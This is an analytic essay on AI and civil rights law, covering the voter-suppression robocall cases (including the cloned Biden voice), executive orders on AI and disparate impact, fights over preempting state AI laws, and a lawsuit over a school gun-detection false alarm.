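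In 2023 Marrero ruled that the men had violated the Voting Rights Act and the Ku Klux Klan Act of 1871, which forbids conspiring to use threats to stop people from supporting a candidate for federal office. The defendants objected that the eight voters had all voted and were all white, but the laws cover failed attempts and do not require a racial motive. The call led Gene Steinberg, who had an old nonviolent conviction, and his partner to go to the polls during the pandemic instead of voting by mail as they had planned. Steinberg later had his name taken off the voter rolls.

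(The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *National Coalition on Black Civic Participation vs. Wohl* page describes the 85,000 calls as going to Black Americans. Hewitt's wording, "largely to Black Americans," is safer, since other people live in those zip codes too, including some of his organization's own clients.)

The hardest legal question was whether the message was a threat. Wohl and Burkman had no power to send the police to anyone's door, so the message could be read as a false warning about what other people would do. Marrero answered that a listener who knew the history of policing, lending and medicine in Black communities could reasonably hear a threat of arrest, financial harm or bodily harm. He added that the government could restrict the message even if it was not a threat, because it consisted of checkable falsehoods about voting procedure, told to frighten voters.

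In Ohio, Wohl and Burkman pleaded guilty to telecommunications fraud, and their sentences included 500 hours of registering voters in minority and low-income communities. The FCC fined them $5,134,500, or $4,500 a call, for the 1,141 calls that reached cell phones without consent. Message Communications paid New York $50,000 and agreed to screen election-related calls. In April 2024 Wohl and Burkman settled the civil suit for $393,000, rising to as much as $1.25 million if they missed payments, according to Democracy Docket's *New York Attorney General Announces Settlement With 2020 Robocall Perpetrators*. In December 2025, more than five years after the calls, a Michigan judge imposed the last sentence, a year of probation for each man, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Burkman and Wohl Sentenced for Intimidating Voters in Robocall Case* (2025).

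### What AI adds to a robocall

Hewitt concluded from the case that even unsophisticated people can target Black voters, and that AI will let them pick out individuals instead of zip codes. He wrote that a list of Black voters could cost as little as 8 cents a person.

At that price, 85,000 names would cost $6,800, almost seven times the $1,000 spent on the calls themselves, which cost about 1.2 cents each. The 8-cent figure is also unreliable. Hewitt's footnote cites a 2013 Forbes article about a data broker that sold lists of rape victims and alcoholics, so the price was ten years old and may never have applied to a list of Black voters. A better list would mean fewer wasted calls and perhaps fewer complaints, since fewer people outside the target group would hear the message.

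His next lesson is that AI makes misleading messages easier to produce. It can save money mainly on recording, since distribution was already cheap. If Wohl had wanted twenty versions of the script, in different languages or for different neighborhoods, actors would have cost him $5,000 at $250 a version. A voice generator could produce all twenty in an afternoon for very little. Hewitt also expected automated follow-up by email, social media and online ads, which would have been too much work for two men in 2020.

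Project 1599 exploited the credibility of real civil rights groups, and a caller using a cloned voice can do the same with a particular person's credibility. Hewitt thought that as fakes spread, people would also start dismissing real recordings as fake, and that communities under constant attack might give up on politics altogether.

### The Biden robocall in New Hampshire

Less than three months after these warnings, a political consultant named Steve Kramer had 9,581 calls placed to likely Democratic voters. The calls went out on January 21, 2024, two days before the New Hampshire Democratic primary, and used what sounded like President Biden's voice to tell voters to "save your vote for the November election."

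The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) reports that Kramer emailed the script to an acquaintance at 8:57 on a Saturday morning and had two finished versions by 10:13. He paid $150 for the recording. He told reporters that sending the calls cost another $500, according to Reuters, or about 5 cents a call. That was more per call than Wohl and Burkman had paid, though AI saved him perhaps $100 on the recording. It also let him produce the message quickly and in the president's voice. He made the calls appear to come from a former state party chair who was running Biden's write-in campaign.

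Hewitt was very quickly proved right about production and trust. The New Hampshire call doesn't support his warning about racial targeting, because Kramer chose recipients by party.

Nobody knows how many voters the call kept at home. A candidate can win easily even when some supporters stay home, so Biden's easy win doesn't prove Kramer's view, reported by Fortune (2024), that the call suppressed no votes. If one in a hundred of the people called had stayed home because of it, about 96 people would have lost their vote, too few to affect the result.

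The FCC fined Kramer $6 million for faking the caller ID, a charge a human impressionist would also have faced. Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, settled for $1 million. In June 2025, however, a jury acquitted Kramer of 11 counts of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate. *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (Ramer, 2025) reports that Kramer called the stunt "my one good deed this year," meant to alert people to the dangers of AI. His lawyers argued that the primary was an unofficial straw poll, because the national party hadn't approved its date, and that Biden wasn't a declared candidate in it.

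Three voters and the League of Women Voters did better in a civil suit under the Voting Rights Act and other laws. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) proposed $7,500 for each voter, though all three had recognized the fake and voted anyway. The final judgment also barred Kramer from sending deceptive AI robocalls anywhere in the country. The League calls the decision a landmark, but Kramer never defended himself, so the court took the allegations as true. It also assumed, without deciding, that private people can sue under section 11(b). Other courts are split on this, and if private people cannot sue, groups like Hewitt's will have to leave these cases to the Justice Department or find another law to sue under.

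The duty Hewitt wanted to place on AI companies might have stopped this call, because Kramer's acquaintance made the voice on a commercial website, Eleven Labs. It would do less to stop someone who runs free voice-cloning software at home.

### The 2024 election

Hewitt had asked the senators to picture an "October surprise" in which deepfakes, realistic fake videos or recordings, target every conceivable candidate. The 2024 election was milder than this scenario. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2024) reviewed known uses of AI in that year's elections around the world and found that half were not meant to deceive. They argued that people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI, which is consistent with the figures for the 2020 robocalls. But they relied on cases that journalists had found, and journalists are much more likely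 to miss a phone call to a few thousand voters than a viral video.

Measuring how well AI persuades people would not settle whether it keeps them from voting, because someone who wrongly believes the polls have closed can stay home without changing her mind about any candidate or policy. A lie about voting has to be believed for only a few hours, and a correction the next day is useless. To find out how many people such lies keep from voting, researchers would need to compare turnout among people who received a deceptive message and people who did not, but they can't send out false polling times as an experiment.

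### The free-speech objection

Wohl and Burkman said that their call was political opinion about voting by mail. Marrero was surely right to reject this argument, given their emails, but it gets stronger as the message gets less threatening. In the New Hampshire case, the Coolidge Reagan Foundation (2024) argued that the plaintiffs were turning a law against racist violence into "a bludgeon against their partisan opponents' political expression." The charge of partisanship is odd, since Kramer was a Democratic consultant. The rest of the argument deserves an answer, because "save your vote" is much less threatening than a warning about arrest.

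Another difficulty with rules against political deepfakes is that satire often depends on putting false words in a politician's mouth. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law on deceptive election deepfakes after the maker of a parody Kamala Harris ad sued. Hewitt's demand that AI services block misinformation has a similar problem, because a company liable for every falsehood will probably refuse to produce a good deal of legitimate political writing.

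He also told the senators that "election deniers should not be allowed back on YouTube." The First Amendment doesn't stop YouTube from excluding people, though it may stop officials from forcing YouTube to. The objection is more about fairness, because banning people instead of posts silences them on every subject for what they said before, and somebody has to decide who counts as an election denier.

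Hewitt's closest thing to a reply predates the forum. In a 2022 interview with CEPA, while discussing platform liability, he said that free speech "should not trump civil rights" and that balancing them does not mean "50/50." This states his priorities clearly, but it won't win in an American court, where a civil rights statute can't override the First Amendment. His organization won the *Wohl* case on grounds that are narrower than his principle and much easier to defend. Without ranking voting above speech, Marrero held that true threats fall outside the First Amendment's protection, and that restricting checkable lies about voting procedure can be consistent with it.

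### The Senate's roadmap

Schumer's group published its conclusions on May 15, 2024, in a 31-page "roadmap" that left the legislation to Senate committees. Miller and colleagues report that, for elections, the senators encouraged watermarks and other ways of marking AI-generated content, along with money to help local election offices prepare. Watermarks may help a platform sort videos, but they would have done little for a New Hampshire voter who received a phone call imitating Biden's voice. On civil rights, the senators said existing laws should apply to AI and asked committees to look for gaps.

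*US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) collected reactions to the Senate's AI report. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union complained that the senators had heard extensive evidence of disparate impact but merely acknowledged that "some have concerns" about it. Spencer Overton, a law professor, counted three uses of the word "bias" in the report, two of them in the appendix. Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference welcomed the report as a "first small step" but objected that its emphasis on innovation overshadowed real harms.

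Hewitt said he was deeply disappointed and that the senators' roadmap was more like a treadmill, with "lots of energy expended, but little forward movement." He also called it "completely devoid" of substantive recommendations on civil rights. That is a little unfair, since the senators did suggest testing and transparency requirements for high-risk uses where necessary. But they didn't propose a ban on algorithmic discrimination or set a deadline. The day the roadmap came out, the Senate Rules Committee took up three bills on AI in elections, including one against deceptive AI content, but none became law.

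## Executive orders, their reversal and the turn to states and courts

While Congress debated, President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on October 30, 2023, was the closest thing to the federal policy Hewitt wanted. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It must rest on powers the Constitution or a statute already gives the president, and it rarely gives private people grounds to sue. A new president can revoke an executive order alone, whereas a statute binds companies until Congress repeals it or a court strikes it down.

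### The Biden order

In the civil rights part of his order, Biden mostly asked agencies to use existing laws. The Justice Department was to coordinate enforcement against algorithmic discrimination, and the Labor Department was to advise federal contractors on avoiding bias in automated hiring. Biden also called for guidance on how fair housing law applies to tenant-screening software and encouraged financial regulators to have lenders check their models for bias. He asked the attorney general to report within a year on AI in criminal justice, including surveillance and crime forecasting.

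None of this gave a new right to a tenant rejected by a scoring program. The order could help her only if officials used the new guidance to bring a case.

Hewitt welcomed the order anyway. In a comment that Skadden Fellowships reproduces, he called it "a critical step" against algorithmic bias and "the beginning of a pathway." But he wanted civil rights protections in every part of life that AI affects, "including the harmful use of AI by law enforcement."

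Hewitt was right that the order was weak on police. A report doesn't stop a department from using a crime-forecasting program, and most American police officers work for cities, counties and states, which the president doesn't command. In March 2024 the White House budget office told federal agencies to test any AI that affects people's rights, including law enforcement tools, or stop using it by December. That went much further than a report, but it didn't apply to city police departments either. In his comment, Hewitt did not name the police uses he would ban.

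### The rescission

President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term. Three days later he told officials to review what agencies had done under it and to undo whatever stood in the way of American dominance in AI.

Hewitt told April Ryan that week that the priority hadn't changed but the "strategy" would. Her article mentions Biden's AI order but not its revocation, so he was responding more to the change of government than to the revocation. His organization had given its data on AI bias to the major presidential campaigns in 2024 and was now trying to get it to Trump officials. He feared that the administration would let companies run amok "by invitation." A Trump staffer told Ryan only that it was early and there was more to come.

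The rescission was a limited setback for Hewitt. It left every civil rights statute in place, and in April 2025 Trump's budget office kept a requirement that federal agencies test high-impact AI before using it, though with much less emphasis on discrimination. The main loss was an administration that wanted its agencies to look for algorithmic discrimination.

### The order against disparate-impact liability

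Trump did more damage to Hewitt's position with an order of April 23, 2025 on disparate impact, or discrimination by effect. The order made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability wherever possible. In it, Trump told all agencies to give low priority to enforcing the laws and rules that create this liability, and to review pending cases and old court settlements that relied on it. He also told the attorney general to begin repealing the disparate-impact rules under Title VI, the part of the 1964 Civil Rights Act that covers schools, hospitals, police departments and other recipients of federal money.

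Biden had asked agencies to apply existing law to algorithms, but Trump told them to stop using disparate impact, the part of that law that fits algorithms best. This matters more than the loss of the AI order. If the law covered only disparate treatment, a Black customer in Hewitt's online shop example would have to prove that somebody chose the pricing rule in order to charge Black people more, and probably nobody did.

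The order could not repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into the text of Title VII, the employment law, in 1991, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers it too. The attorneys general of Massachusetts and 13 other states, in their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* (2026), wrote that neither the president nor federal agencies can rewrite laws passed by Congress or change state law by executive order. They are opponents of the administration, but on this point they are describing basic law. (Trump's order did ask the attorney general to look for grounds on which federal law might override state disparate-impact laws.)

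How much protection remains depends on who can sue. A rejected job applicant can still take an employer to court under Title VII. But the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals can't sue to enforce the disparate-impact rules under Title VI. If a federally funded hospital, without intending to discriminate, uses an algorithm that underestimates how sick Black patients are, the patients need a federal agency to act for them. In December 2025 the Justice Department deleted the disparate-impact provisions from its own Title VI rules, which had covered police departments that receive its grants.

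The administration argues that employers who fear a lawsuit over unequal results will protect themselves by favoring some races over others. Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission under Biden, answers in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that the law forbids only unjustified gaps and protects workers of every race. Employers can drop a useless test without favoring anyone. Burrows cites a 2021 settlement for women whom a trucking company had rejected because of a test it couldn't connect to the job, although many of them had already done the work successfully.

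The administration's argument is stronger when the test is useful and the racial gap in results is large. The employer must pay lawyers and statisticians to defend the test, and quietly adjusting the results may look cheaper. But adjusting results by race is disparate treatment, which the government can prosecute without abandoning disparate impact.

### Preemption and the states

As federal agencies withdraw, state law becomes the main source of public enforcement, and the Trump administration wants to limit that too. Congress has so far declined to preempt state AI laws, meaning to displace them with federal law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That November, House Republican leaders considered using the annual defense bill for a second attempt, according to Alvarez (2025) in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of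 State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*. By December 2, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise was saying that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

Nine days later Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration finds too burdensome. It singled out Colorado on the grounds that a ban on algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to give false results. The administration has also pressured Republican allies in Florida and Utah, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026).

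The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, contends that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). The claim is right about the president but too broad about agencies, since a federal regulation can override state law if Congress gave the agency the power to issue it. Trump's December order works through lawsuits, money and persuasion, and does not override any state law by itself.

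The administration needs Congress to displace state laws generally. On March 20, 2026, the White House published a framework that asked Congress to preempt state laws on AI developers' liability without creating a new regulator (Bloomberg Government, *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws*, 2026). The White House wanted a law by the end of the year. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft that would block states from regulating AI development for three years and make the leading AI companies open up their models (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026).

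Neither had become law by early December. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects that the Democrats' midterm gains won't end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard.

The effect of a freeze on regulating AI "development" depends largely on what that word covers. Since January 2026, Illinois has forbidden employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect on workers, or to use zip codes as a proxy for a protected characteristic. Both rules apply to employers that use AI, so they might remain in force under such a freeze. A state rule requiring developers to test a screening tool before selling it might not, and testing by developers is central to Hewitt's proposals.

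Colorado's 2024 law came closest to those proposals. As passed, it required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in areas such as jobs, housing and lending, and it required deployers to assess their systems. Only the state attorney general could enforce it. Legislators postponed it to June 2026 before it took effect, so it can't yet be cited as proof that such laws work or fail. In October, Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI* described a court fight over Colorado as the test case.

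The first argument for one national rule is the cost of complying with different state laws. A small company that sells a résumé screener in ten states could face ten definitions of discrimination and ten sets of paperwork for the same product. It can usually comply by following the strictest rule everywhere, which is expensive, but sometimes the rules conflict, for example if one state demands an audit using applicants' race and another restricts collecting it.

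The other common argument is that a patchwork of state laws will "slow us in the race against China", as Josh Vlasto of the pro-industry political committee Leading the Future put it (BusinessGhana's *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown*). This is more persuasive for rules on building the most powerful models than for rules on screening tenants, because an audit of a landlord's software in Denver is unlikely to affect which country leads in AI.

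Hewitt argues the other side in a September 2026 essay, "Why State Law is Critical to Holding Tech Companies Accountable and Protecting Civil Rights." It appears in *Our Tech, Our Future*, a Leadership Conference collection by Akinwumi, Burrows and colleagues.

The best argument for state law is that Congress hasn't passed a ban on algorithmic discrimination, and the federal agencies that could enforce existing discrimination bans are retreating. State attorneys general can act without waiting for either. American civil rights law has also long let states go further than Congress, and Title VII generally leaves stronger state laws in place. But a state law protects only people in that state. A Black applicant in a state with no such law gets little from Colorado's or Illinois's, which is why Hewitt has spent three years asking for a federal one.

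These positions are easier to reconcile than the politics suggests. Congress could set a national minimum, let states add to it, and require them to accept a common audit. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, argues that preemption will need a bipartisan compromise in any case. Preempting state laws without replacing them would be much harder to defend, though Nathan Leamer, who runs Leading the Future's advocacy arm, supports doing so. He told TechCrunch that fraud and product liability laws are enough, and that companies should move fast and deal with problems in court later. But the White House framework would limit that option by shielding developers from some of those lawsuits.

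### A false alarm in Baltimore County

Hewitt's organization has brought a case that tests Leamer's view. On November 17, 2026, it filed *Allen v. Omnilert* in the Circuit Court for Baltimore County, Maryland, on behalf of four Black teenagers whom police handcuffed after software mistook a bag of chips for a gun.

Omnilert, a Virginia company, sells software that searches security camera footage for firearms. On October 20, 2025, Taki Allen, then 16, was waiting outside Kenwood High School with three friends after football practice, holding a bag of Doritos. *Lawyers’ Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026), from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, reports that the software put the probability of a gun at 90 percent.

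The students allege that people then made one mistake after another. Omnilert's reviewers missed the error and forwarded the alert. School and police officials recognized the error and canceled the alert within two minutes. More than ten minutes later, the principal sent a screenshot to the school's police officer without checking whether the alert was still active. The officer passed it on, and six police cars came. Raw Story's *Cops swarmed teens with guns drawn after AI mistook Doritos* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, many of the officers had their guns drawn, and one told the students after the search that "AI is not the best."

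Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) also reports that safety staff cancelled the alert by 7:06 p.m. and that the principal contacted the officer at 7:17. Under the district's procedure, principals received alerts only for their information, and trained safety staff decided whether to call the police.

The students are suing Omnilert, the county, the school board, and individual school and police officials. They accuse Omnilert of negligence, the police of stopping and searching them unlawfully, and school officials of failing to set up procedures for false alerts. They want compensatory and punitive damages, and an order barring the county and its schools from using the system, or a similar one, until they have proper procedures for checking alerts, passing on cancellations and training staff.

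Omnilert apologized to the students, saying the incident "should not have happened," but it defended the software (WCBM's *Students sue Baltimore Co. schools and AI company after bag of chips* (2026)). The company said the system refers anything that could be a gun to trained people because missing a real one is the worst outcome, and that everyone who received this alert also received the cancellation. The schools and the police declined to comment on the suit.

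Maryland's inspector general for education had already investigated. The Baltimore Banner reported that the district had received thousands of alerts since 2023 and that fewer than 1 percent required a call to the police. An alert can be correct and still not need police, such as when the gun belongs to the school's own officer. But if most alerts have scores near 90 percent, a principal who reads the score as the chance of a dangerous gunman will be wrong nearly every time. The inspector general also found that someone zooming in on the image on a phone could miss the cancellation message. The office could not verify the in-person training that the district said it had given.

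The inspector general concluded that the software "did not show any bias," on the grounds that it detects objects and doesn't use race or gender. This reasoning is weak because software that doesn't use race can still make more mistakes about one group. Checking for this would require comparing how often false alerts involve Black and white students, adjusted for how many of each appear on camera. The Banner's account of the investigation mentions no such comparison. Allen's grandfather raised the separate question of whether the principal would have called the police on white students.

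The organization's summary of the suit lists no discrimination claims. The suit relies on ordinary law on negligence and police searches, which may well be adequate here. A court can compensate the students, and their lawyers can demand internal records about earlier false alerts. A large award would also give every company that sells such software a reason to be careful.

But the lawsuit came almost 13 months after the police arrived. Allen said he had wondered whether the officers were going to kill him, and damages can't undo what happened that evening. The district's contract with Omnilert ends in 2027, so a court order might come after the district has stopped using the system. The four students also knew immediately that something had gone wrong, while most people rejected because of a hidden score do not.

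Testing beforehand could have measured how often the software mistakes ordinary objects for guns. It would also need to count missed guns, because a system that raises fewer false alarms may miss more guns. In Nashville, a survivor of a school shooting sued Omnilert in May 2026 because its software gave no alert before the gunfire began (SecurityInfoWatch's *AI Gun Detection on Trial*). Omnilert has said the gunman was too far from the cameras.

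Testing only the software would have missed the failure that mattered most at Kenwood, because the people responsible for catching the error did catch it. The district might have exposed that failure with a drill, by sending a false alert one evening after practice, canceling it, and watching what the principal did.

The AI Civil Rights Act would not require that drill. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law acknowledges on its *Omnilert* page that the bill applies to private companies, so it would require Omnilert to assess the danger of false alerts but would not change the school's or the police's procedures. For those, the organization recommends that dispatch systems log cancellations automatically, that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending anyone, and that officers know when a call began with an AI alert.
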